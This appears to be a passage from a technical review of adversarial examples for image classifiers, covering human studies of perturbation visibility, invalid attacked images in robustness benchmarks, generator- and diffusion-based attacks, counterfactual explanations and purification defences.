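| 71.1% | 80 to 140 for the three recognisable classes | Deer, dog, horse |

The pictures from the last two networks fit the earlier finding that the gradients of robust networks resemble objects. The researchers judged what was recognisable themselves and did not ask participants.

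### Dimensions inherited from the starting noise

The figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because the search starts from noise, which already has the highest possible dimension. If the search barely changes the picture, the final images will have nearly the same participation ratio as the starting noise, regardless of what the network has learned.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared L2 distance between the initial and final images. For the networks with the highest ratios, this distance was close to zero, so the images had barely changed. Two unrelated noise images are typically 512 apart.

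We can also work out what ratio the noise would have by itself. With N samples in D dimensions, chance variation between samples lowers the measured ratio from D to about

D / (1 + D/N)

With D = 3,072 and the million samples they used, this gives 3,063. At ImageNet size it gives about 130,800. The reported values were about 3,060 and more than 130,000, so leaving out the classifier would give practically the same results. Two other measurements support this. The variances of the standard network's images cluster narrowly around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. The images' power spectrum is also flat, like that of static.

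A similar result for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, supports the same conclusion. Researchers searched for pictures that CLIP would match closely to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and for pictures it would match closely to a string of random letters. The two sets of pictures had indistinguishable dimensions. If the dimension reflected how CLIP represents bedrooms, it ought to have been different for the random letters.

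Noise left over from the starting image cannot explain the low ratios. In the networks with the lowest ratios, the squared distance from the starting image was about 600, more than that between two unrelated noise pictures, so the search had overwritten the original noise. A ratio of 250 therefore reflects something about the network.

But the link between dimension and robustness has another possible explanation. When a network is trained to resist perturbations, a picture must change more before the network's probabilities change much. A longer search erases more of the noise, which lowers the participation ratio. The robust networks may therefore have low ratios because their images had to change more. Salvatore and colleagues argue the reverse, that the images have to change more because the sets have fewer dimensions. A correlation across 18 networks is consistent with both explanations.

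Starting the search from photographs instead of noise could help separate the two. By the argument above, a standard network's images would then keep the low dimension of the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did repeat the search from photographs, but to compare distances. The distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely related to them across networks.

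A network's probabilities vary continuously with the pixels, so an image with a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. Strictly speaking, each set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and standard networks. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a particular collection of images spreads over those dimensions.

The photographs are also not quite the human counterpart of the network's set, because people recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures that no CIFAR-10 photograph resembles. The threshold of 0.9 would also exclude many real photographs of dogs from a robust network's set for "dog", since robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on photographs that they classify correctly.

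A tiny perturbation can turn almost any noise picture into an image that a standard network confidently calls a cat or a truck, though no person would call it either. This demonstrates the network's sensitivity to small changes but doesn't yet explain it.

### Noticing a change

People can tell that someone has altered a picture and still give it the same label. For example, faint static over a picture of a bird is easy to see, but people would still label the picture a bird.

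Redgrave and Czajka tested the first of these in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, 224 pixels on a side: ten photographs, each in its original form and with adversarial perturbations at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants said whether each picture was perturbed. They nearly always missed the faintest perturbations, but detected more than half of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

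Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, so a participant who answered "perturbed" every time would have been right 80% of the time and caught every attack. Few people seem to have done this, because the detection rate at 1/255 was low. A picture perturbed that little is nearly identical to the original, so participants presumably didn't often call the originals perturbed either.

People often missed the smaller perturbations in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). The perturbations are meant to protect photographs of faces by spoiling any image generator trained on them. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered face next to its original, with 30 pairs at each budget, and said which of the two was perturbed or that both were the same. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

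Xu and colleagues interpret 35% as chance, because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "both the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference and honestly said so would have scored 0%, and one who always guessed between the two pictures would have scored 50%. Let d be the share of pairs in which a volunteer really notices the change, and s the share of the other pairs in which the volunteer answers "the same" instead of guessing. The share of correct answers is then

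d + (1 − d)(1 − s)/2

At 4/255, the result fits any value of d from 0 (if s is 30%) to 35% (if s is 100%). The range for d is 22% to 61% at 8/255, and 77% to 88% at 16/255. The study shows that most people miss the change at 4/255, but not that everyone does.

Even the top of the range at 8/255 is well below the 80% that Redgrave and Czajka report. The difference is surprising at first, because comparing a picture with its original ought to be easier than judging it alone. Several features of the two studies could explain it:

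| | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Display | One picture at a time | Altered picture beside the original |
| Resolution | 224 × 224 | High-resolution photographs |
| Perturbation made against | A bird classifier | An image generator |
| Versions of each picture | Five, from clean to 8/255 | An original and an altered copy in each pair |
| Noticed at 4/255 | More than half | 0% to 35% |
| Noticed at 8/255 | Over 80% | 22% to 61% |

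Participants in the bird study learned what to look for before they began, because they saw a clean picture with a copy perturbed at 8/255, and then another with a copy at 1/255. They also saw each bird five times, so the most heavily perturbed version could help them spot the noise in the others. Resolution probably matters too, because opposite changes in neighbouring pixels blur together when a screen fits more pixels into the same area. The pattern of the noise may differ as well, because a generator's gradient need not resemble a classifier's. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

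Both studies also asked people to look for tampering. Someone who is sorting photographs for another reason would presumably notice less.

### Changing the label

Sharif and colleagues used a budget about three times the usual 8/255, so their studies left open whether 8/255 can change what people see in a CIFAR-10 picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that it can, even when the attacker isn't trying to mislead people.

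They first trained a network that set a new record for CIFAR-10. It classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at 8/255. Under attack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then labelled the attacked version of each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. Afterwards, the three people labelled the originals too.

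Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set.

Of the invalid images, 39% were described as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people made the same mistake. For example, a deceptive picture of a cat might look clearly like a dog. The others are ambiguous and show no clear object. People can fail to notice a change even when the original label is no longer correct, because someone who sees a convincing dog and has never seen the original cat has no reason to suspect that the image was altered.

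The paper also gives a separate figure of about 10%, which is the estimated human error on the full attacked test set. On average, people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

The attack accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5% error. The people did about 25 percentage points better on the originals of the same images, at roughly 89%, so they would have mislabelled about a tenth of these pictures without any perturbation. The 2,629 images also include the 632 that the network misclassified before any attack. Some of these are probably poor photographs, and the rule would count them as invalid even if the perturbation had changed nothing that people can see.

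The rule can also bias the count in the opposite direction, because one confident vote makes an image valid even if the other two people confidently see a different animal. The count of 727 could therefore be too high or too low, and with three raters from the research team there is no good way to tell. There is much less doubt that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer show the labeled animal, since each of the three people scored at least 21 points lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones.

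The share of invalid images also depends on the network attacked. This attack followed the gradients of an exceptionally robust network, and those gradients tend to look like features of objects. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which adversarial images misled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. An attack on a standard network at the same budget would probably make fewer images invalid, because its perturbations look like noise. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that its attacks on networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph did not interfere with people's performance on the same task.

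### What invalid images do to robustness scores

A robustness score is the share of test images that a network still gives the original label under attack. If an attack turns a cat into a convincing dog, the answer "dog" counts as an error. A network that labeled every image as a person would would therefore score below 100% under such an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. This raises their network's score from 73.71% (7,371 out of 10,000) to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273), and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points. Including invalid images therefore understates the accuracy of robust networks, but it does not explain why people do so much better.

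The correction is hard to apply to other networks. Each network has its own gradients, so the attack produces a different perturbation for each one and may spoil different pictures. For a fair comparison, people would have to check the attacked images again for every new network. These checks would become more necessary as networks improve, if the perturbations continue to look more and more like real objects.

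Bartoldson and colleagues also found evidence for a ceiling by training networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitting formulas that predict robustness from network size, the amount of training data and image quality. The predicted accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They regard the match with the human figure as support for both numbers. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on a few raters and one network, and the prediction extends far beyond any network anyone has trained. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their record network took a little over 10²¹.

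The same problem can affect training. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so the network learns a wrong answer from an invalid image. Preliminary results by Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training create such images. This may be one reason training with larger budgets reduces accuracy, since more of the perturbed images would then have the wrong label.

### Shifting people's choices

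A perturbation may make people somewhat more likely to give a wrong answer, even if most still give the right one.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which adversarial images misled people, including one by Veerabadran and colleagues (2023). These studies used pictures of higher resolution than CIFAR-10's or different limits on the perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues found the effect on ImageNet photographs with L2 perturbations that researchers usually assume are too small for people to notice. In a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations made with networks that had no robustness training misled people only when they saw the pictures briefly. When the perturbations are made with robust networks, extra viewing time may not help people avoid being misled.

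These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial perturbations contain only noise. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 280 images pushed people towards the same wrong answer as the network, whereas random noise would only have made people less accurate. The perturbations of a robust network evidently contain some of what people use to recognise objects. The results of Elsayed and colleagues hint that those of standard networks contain a little of it too, though not enough to mislead people who look for longer.

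### Large changes the classifier ignores

The usual attack looks for a small change that alters the label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looks for the opposite, a large change that leaves the classifier's label as it was:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

where f(x′) is the label that the network gives to the changed image and y is the correct label of the original. The procedure resembles projected gradient descent with both directions reversed. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it. If the image is then less than ε away from the original, the procedure pushes it out to that distance, where the usual attack would pull it in.

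On CIFAR-10, the attacked networks still classified every image correctly, with confidence close to 100%, at L2 distances up to about 16. A perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about 74 levels out of 255 on average and is as large as the content of the picture. People looking at the result see coloured noise instead of the object.

Borji tested this on five people, who chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or answered "cannot tell". As a control, they also saw images with random noise of the same L2 length. The table also includes results for a second network, which was not used to make the images. The first network scored 100% throughout on the images made against it.

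| L2 length of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in levels | 0 | 12 | 23 | 37 | 74 |
| People, gradient-based change | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| Second network, gradient-based change | 93% | 97% | 80% | 64% | 49% |
| Second network, random noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 15% |

Five people gave only 260 answers in total, and the 8% in the last column is one correct answer out of 12. The drop from 88% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in people's accuracy between the gradient-based change and random noise are not reliable.

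Borji uses the second network as a stand-in for human viewers, to test more images than five people could. It is a poor substitute at the largest distance, because it still recovers the label of about half the images while people recover almost none. The changed images must therefore still contain evidence of the class that a different network can use and people cannot, which is how Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features. The evidence that networks share seems to shrink with more complex pictures. On ten ImageNet classes, a second network recovered the label for about 10% of the images at a distance of 30 and for none at 100, although the first network still classified all of them correctly.

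These images support part of what Salvatore and colleagues claim, and they avoid the problem of the starting noise because the search begins at a photograph. The search ends far from that photograph, at coloured noise, and a network confidently labels both "frog". The images do not show that most of pixel space is filled with others like them, because the search looks for directions in which the label stays the same. Random noise of the same length made the second network fail much sooner.

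Adversarial training did not prevent the effect. A network trained this way, which classified 45% of images correctly under an ordinary attack, still kept its label on every heavily changed image. Adversarial training only teaches the network to classify correctly within a small distance of each photograph, so we have little reason to expect it to help at ten times that distance. The network was also only moderately robust. In the experiments of Salvatore and colleagues, a network with 43% accuracy under attack likewise gave confident labels to images that looked like noise, and only more robust networks yielded recognisable images. Borji did not ask people to judge the images made against the adversarially trained network, so they may be easier to recognise than the others.

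The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on people, as a comparison with the results of Bartoldson and colleagues shows. Their perturbations, limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and so to an L2 length of 1.74, lowered people's accuracy by about 25 points on images that had fooled a robust network. Borji's changes did not measurably lower accuracy, despite a length of 2.5. Part of the difference arises because Bartoldson and colleagues tested only images that had fooled their network, many of which are difficult. The direction of the change probably explains much of the rest. A robust network's gradient points partly towards the features of another class, while Borji's procedure moves each image in directions that keep its own class probable.

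### What counts as acceptable

The largest acceptable perturbation depends on what it has to avoid. If it has to go unnoticed, the limit for ordinary photographs is roughly 2/255 to 4/255 when viewers know what to look for, and possibly higher when they do not. Redgrave and Czajka therefore argue that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to spot to count as successful, and that defenders should worry more about smaller ones. This makes sense when a person checks the images, but many classifiers run unsupervised, where it hardly matters whether someone could have noticed the perturbation.

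A robustness test requires the picture to keep its label, but the noise can be visible. Whether the label still fits depends more on the perturbation's pattern than on its size. On CIFAR-10, people can still recognise most of the objects when noise-like changes are several times larger than usual, while a change of 8/255 made with a robust network's gradient can already make the label wrong for some images. No single size limit suits both kinds of perturbation, so Bartoldson and colleagues ask for attacks that check whether the label still fits, though for now only people can do this.

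A stricter standard would require that a perturbation not change people's answers, including the mistakes they make at a glance. The studies of people who saw images briefly suggest that some perturbations within the size limits researchers consider safe would not meet this standard. No benchmark applies it, and doing so would be difficult because detecting a small shift in people's answers takes many more responses than detecting a changed label.

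The classifier's output cannot be used to answer any of these questions, because an unchanged label is no evidence that a picture still shows the same thing. Borji's images kept the right label with full confidence after the object had disappeared.

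## Larger changes that stay close to natural images

To make a large, natural-looking change, an attacker can get approximate tangent directions from an image generator. A generator G turns a latent code z into an image x = G(z). Its Jacobian J is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per number in z. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that number increases. The columns are tangent to the surface of images that the generator can produce.

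### Passing the gradient through a generator

Let Δ be the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the code:

JᵀΔ

For each code number, this multiplies every pixel's derivative by the rate at which the code number changes that pixel, then adds up the products. Any part of Δ that is perpendicular to all the columns of J contributes nothing. A small step of size η along the latent gradient changes the code by ηJᵀΔ and the image by about

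ηJJᵀΔ

This is a combination of the columns of J, so it lies in the generator's tangent space. The loss rises by about η‖JᵀΔ‖₂², which is never negative.

In a simple example, pictures have only two pixels and the second value is always the square of the first, so G(z) = (z, z²). At z = 0.5 the picture is (0.5, 0.25) and J is the single column (1, 1). If the loss gradient there is Δ = (−3, 4), which is 82 degrees away from the curve, then JᵀΔ = −3 + 4 = 1 and JJᵀΔ = (1, 1). A step along Δ would darken the first pixel, but the redirected step JJᵀΔ brightens both.

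With η = 0.01, the code becomes 0.51 and the picture becomes (0.51, 0.2601), which is exactly on the curve. The loss rises by about 0.01. A step of the same length along Δ would raise the loss by about 0.07 but end 0.014 from the curve, nearly the full length of the step. The smaller rise along the curve is why on-manifold attacks on real images need several times the distance.

The redirected step differs from the on-manifold component of Δ, which is J(JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀΔ, or (0.5, 0.5) in this example. With one code number the two differ only in length, but with several they can also differ in direction. If one code number moves the picture ten times as far as another, in a perpendicular direction, JJᵀ weights the first direction 100 times as heavily. A latent attack therefore depends partly on how the generator uses its code. Neither formula ensures that the true label stays the same.

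### Generating adversarial images from scratch

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original photograph altogether. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network whose task is to tell its images from real ones. Theirs takes a class label as well as a random code. The attack follows the latent gradient to reduce a sum of three terms:

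L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ is small when the attacked classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. L₁ penalises code numbers that move too far from their random starting values, which keeps the search from always ending at the same image. L₂ is small when another classifier, trained together with the generator, still assigns the image to the intended class. There is no original image, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit.

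Song and colleagues argue that this works because the effects of many small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for pixels. A code has fewer numbers than a picture has pixels, but each number can change the whole picture.

They attacked two networks for handwritten digits whose certified defences come with mathematical proofs that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can fool the networks on at most 35% and 5.8% of digits. Five online workers labelled each generated image, and an attack counted as successful if the majority gave the intended label. The attacks succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. The proofs still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images. Against adversarially trained networks for digits, house numbers and faces, the attack succeeded 84% to 91% of the time.

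The test of certified defences included only images that fooled the classifier, so the success rate is the share of images that people gave the intended label. For the digit 1, it was only 48% for one network and 57% for the other. The attack searches for images that the classifier doesn't give the intended label. It can easily do this by generating badly drawn 1s, and the classifier may have been right about many of them.

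To test realism, Song and colleagues allowed an ordinary pixel attack to make larger changes until it succeeded about as often as their own attack. They then paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked people to pick out the artificial one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Certified network | Attack | Success | Picked out by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pixels, budget 0.31 | 86.0% | 92.9% |
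| First | Generator | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| Second | Pixels, budget 0.2 | 83.5% | 87.6% |
| Second | Generator | 88.8% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were more natural than the noisy ones, but people still spotted about three quarters of them. The errors were also largely specific to the attacked network. Song and colleagues took images that had fooled an adversarially trained network, kept only those that people had labelled as intended, and gave them to five other classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 77% to 95%.

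### Denoising between gradient steps

A diffusion model can pull an altered picture back towards natural images. First we add a moderate amount of random noise, which hides fine detail, and then the model removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, built this into projected gradient descent:

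1. Add noise to the current image and denoise it.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and carry the gradient back through the denoising to the pixels of the current image.
3. Take the usual sign step with this gradient, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then denoise the result once more.

The second step again computes JᵀΔ, but J is now the Jacobian of the denoising. Changes that the diffusion model would erase hardly affect the denoised image, so they get little weight in the gradient.

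Xue and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. A faster version of the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at this budget and 98.8% at 8/255. It halves the running time by replacing J with a constant, so it no longer redirects the gradient. Any realism in its output must therefore come from denoising the picture.

In a test of realism, 87 people saw ten photographs, each beside an ordinary adversarial version and a diffusion-guided one, and chose every picture that looked realistic. They chose the diffusion-guided versions more often than the ordinary adversarial ones. Both attacks had the same budget, so the difference must come from the pattern of the change. The diffusion-guided perturbations are smoother and follow the local structure of the photograph.

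A picture changed within a budget of 16/255, two to four times the usual one, still shows the same scene from the same angle. Xue and colleagues dropped the budget only for printed patches, which they attached to real objects and photographed. While designing a patch, they averaged the loss over random sizes, positions and lighting. A patch made from a picture of a cat led the classifier to label a backpack a Yorkshire terrier. The patch is a large and fairly natural change, but it makes the correct label less clear because the photograph shows an animal as well as a backpack.

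### Is resizing a projection?

Running a diffusion model at every step takes a lot of computation. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) proposes an anchoring operation, which replaces the current image with one that is close to it, within the budget, and near the manifold. A diffusion model can do this, but by default the method shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again.

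A projection onto the manifold would leave a natural photograph unchanged and remove any unnatural pattern. Resizing does neither, because it softens the sharp edges in every photograph and hardly affects a smooth artificial wave like the one Corbino added to a photograph of peppers. It also removes far too few directions. An ImageNet picture shrunk from 224 to 201 pixels per side still has 201 × 201 × 3 = 121,203 values, while Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the manifold's dimension is 43.

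Resizing is better described as a mild blur. The attack replaces the gradient Δ with PᵀΔ, where P is the resizing matrix, and this smooths out the gradient's finest detail. The attack does not resize the finished image. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that operations that take little compute do not necessarily solve the projection problem, and they call them empirical approximations.

To test whether perturbations made against one network also fool others, they computed perturbations for 5,000 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), and tried them on 12 other networks. The method also learns a starting perturbation that works on slightly altered copies of the ResNet-50. The table gives the average success rate on those 12 networks with the method added to projected gradient descent.

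| Operation | Learned start | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15.2% |
| Resizing | No | 20.2% |
| None | Yes | 20.0% |
| Learned denoiser | Yes | 21.3% |
| Compact diffusion model | Yes | 25.4% |
| Removing high frequencies | Yes | 25.9% |
| Rounding to fewer brightness levels | Yes | 28.6% |
| Resizing | Yes | 28.6% |
| Two larger diffusion models | Yes | 32.7% and 33.1% |

The two best results come from diffusion models, as expected if staying near the manifold of natural images helps perturbations transfer. But rounding the brightness values, which produces visible bands in a smooth sky, did better than a learned denoiser and a compact diffusion model, so closeness to natural images cannot explain the whole ranking. Resizing may help because it stops the attack from relying on fine detail that matters only to the ResNet-50. The perturbation budget is also ordinary, so these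 results do not show that anchoring permits larger changes.

### When the true label changes

Making a realistic change to an image larger can turn a successful attack into a correct classification. A series of realistic images can lead gradually from a cat to a dog. Suppose the true label changes after a distance of 5 from the first image, but the network's prediction changes from cat to dog after 2. At a distance of 3, the image still shows a cat, so the network is wrong. At a distance of 6, it shows a dog, so the same prediction is correct.

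Kindermans and Staats saw this on their curves. They also object to the common assumption that each class has a separate manifold. They point out that even a handwritten 7 and 1 can be indistinguishable, so an attack can move from one class to the other without leaving the natural images. No formula gives the true label of a photograph, so people need to judge validity.

A network can also fail by keeping the same answer when a small change alters an image's true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. In the paper's experiments, human labellers assigned the changed images to a different class, even though the changes were within the range where some networks provably don't change their answer.

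The proof of robustness guarantees this kind of error. The 7 and the 9 from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* are 3.21 apart in L2, so a network that provably labels everything within 3.5 of that 7 as a 7 must also call the 9 a 7. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defences against ordinary perturbations reduce accuracy on invariance-based ones, so resisting both will take new methods. They trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust, so a network can classify the dataset well while ignoring changes that matter to people.

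| | Network's answer changes | Network's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Ordinary adversarial image | Correct |
| True label changes | Correct, if the new answer is right | Invariance-based adversarial image |

A safe budget must be smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some researchers want the object to change, as in a counterfactual explanation, which shows how a picture would have to differ for a classifier to give another answer. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines it as the smallest change that produces the desired output and is meaningful to people. A developer might ask what would make a particular network classify a chimpanzee as a gorilla, then check whether the changes involve the animal or something irrelevant.

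Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, require that the classifier give the target class high probability, that the image look natural, and that it stay as close as possible to the original. The first requirement, which they call validity, concerns the classifier's prediction and not the true label, so an adversarial image against a standard network meets it without showing the target class.

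The method adds noise to a photograph, up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, and then removes it in 100 steps. Each step combines the diffusion model's prediction with two gradients, one that makes the target class more probable and one that pulls the image back towards the original. The method rescales both gradients at every step, so the same settings can be used for different images and classifiers.

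With a standard network, this hardly changed the pictures, and the small changes had no visible connection to the target class, even though the network's confidence in that class could reach 99%. A diffusion model keeps the picture natural, but it cannot ensure that the object changes before the classifier's answer does.

To get visible changes, Augustin and colleagues also use the gradient of a robust network. They turn it towards the standard network's gradient until the angle between the two is at most α. As long as α is below 90 degrees, a small step in the resulting direction still increases the standard network's probability for the target class. They report that their images were more realistic than those from two earlier methods on a statistical measure, and that the changes were more meaningful in a user study.

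However, much of what people see in these explanations may come from the robust network. For example, if the two gradients are perpendicular and α is 60 degrees, 75% of the step's squared length lies along the robust network's gradient. The explanation then shows a change that the standard network responds to, but not necessarily the features it usually relies on.

Such methods are hard to compare. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) note in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that evaluation procedures vary widely and often consist of inspecting a few examples or running a small user study.

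The same image can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial image. Suppose the smallest realistic change that switches a classifier's label from "cow" to "camel" is replacing the grass with sand. The explanation exposes a flaw in the classifier, and the image is also adversarial because people still see a cow.

### Removing perturbations by projection

If ordinary perturbations are mostly off-manifold, projecting an attacked image back onto the manifold should remove most of their effect. Purification defences apply this idea by passing every image through a generative model before classifying it.

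Xue and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with a diffusion model as the purifier, at a budget of 16/255. After purification, the ResNet-50 still misclassified 35% of the images with ordinary perturbations and 72% of the images made by their own attack. The second figure rose to 88% when they skipped the attack's last denoising step. Some of these errors may come from the purifier, since denoising can damage a picture.

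The difference may simply arise because the attack had already computed its loss through the same diffusion model, so it selected perturbations that this model does not remove. They attribute the difference to their perturbations being closer to natural images, but the images that resisted purification best were those without the last denoising step, which are noisier and less realistic.

The results of Liu and colleagues on defences also have a simpler explanation than closeness to the manifold. Their method, with resizing, made the perturbations more effective in general rather than specifically harder to remove. It raised the average success rate of projected gradient descent from 12.6% to 22.2% against five defences, which included a denoiser and JPEG compression. Success against the 12 networks in the main test rose by a similar factor, from 15.2% to 28.6%.

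Purification has generally worked well against attackers who ignore it and much less well against those who account for it. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers defeated the early defences built on generative models. Diffusion models revived the idea, notably in a 2022 method by Nie and colleagues, but later re-evaluations, including one by Lee and Kim in 2023, found considerably less robustness than the first tests had suggested. A purifier adds fresh random noise each time it runs, and computing gradients through all its denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Tests that approximate those gradients poorly can make the defence look stronger than it is.

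Neither outcome reliably shows whether a perturbation lies off the manifold. Adding noise and removing it also erases fine natural texture, so a perturbation may disappear just because it is faint and detailed. A perturbation that survives may exploit errors in the generative model's estimate of which images are natural. Kindermans and Staats therefore attribute the defences' failures to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than to the idea behind the defences.

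Their curves show how well a perfect projection could defend the network, because it would restrict the attacker to moving along the manifold. Even the strongest attack they found there rarely fooled the network. Projection may protect less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attack needed an average L2 distance only slightly larger than a budget of 8/255 allows.
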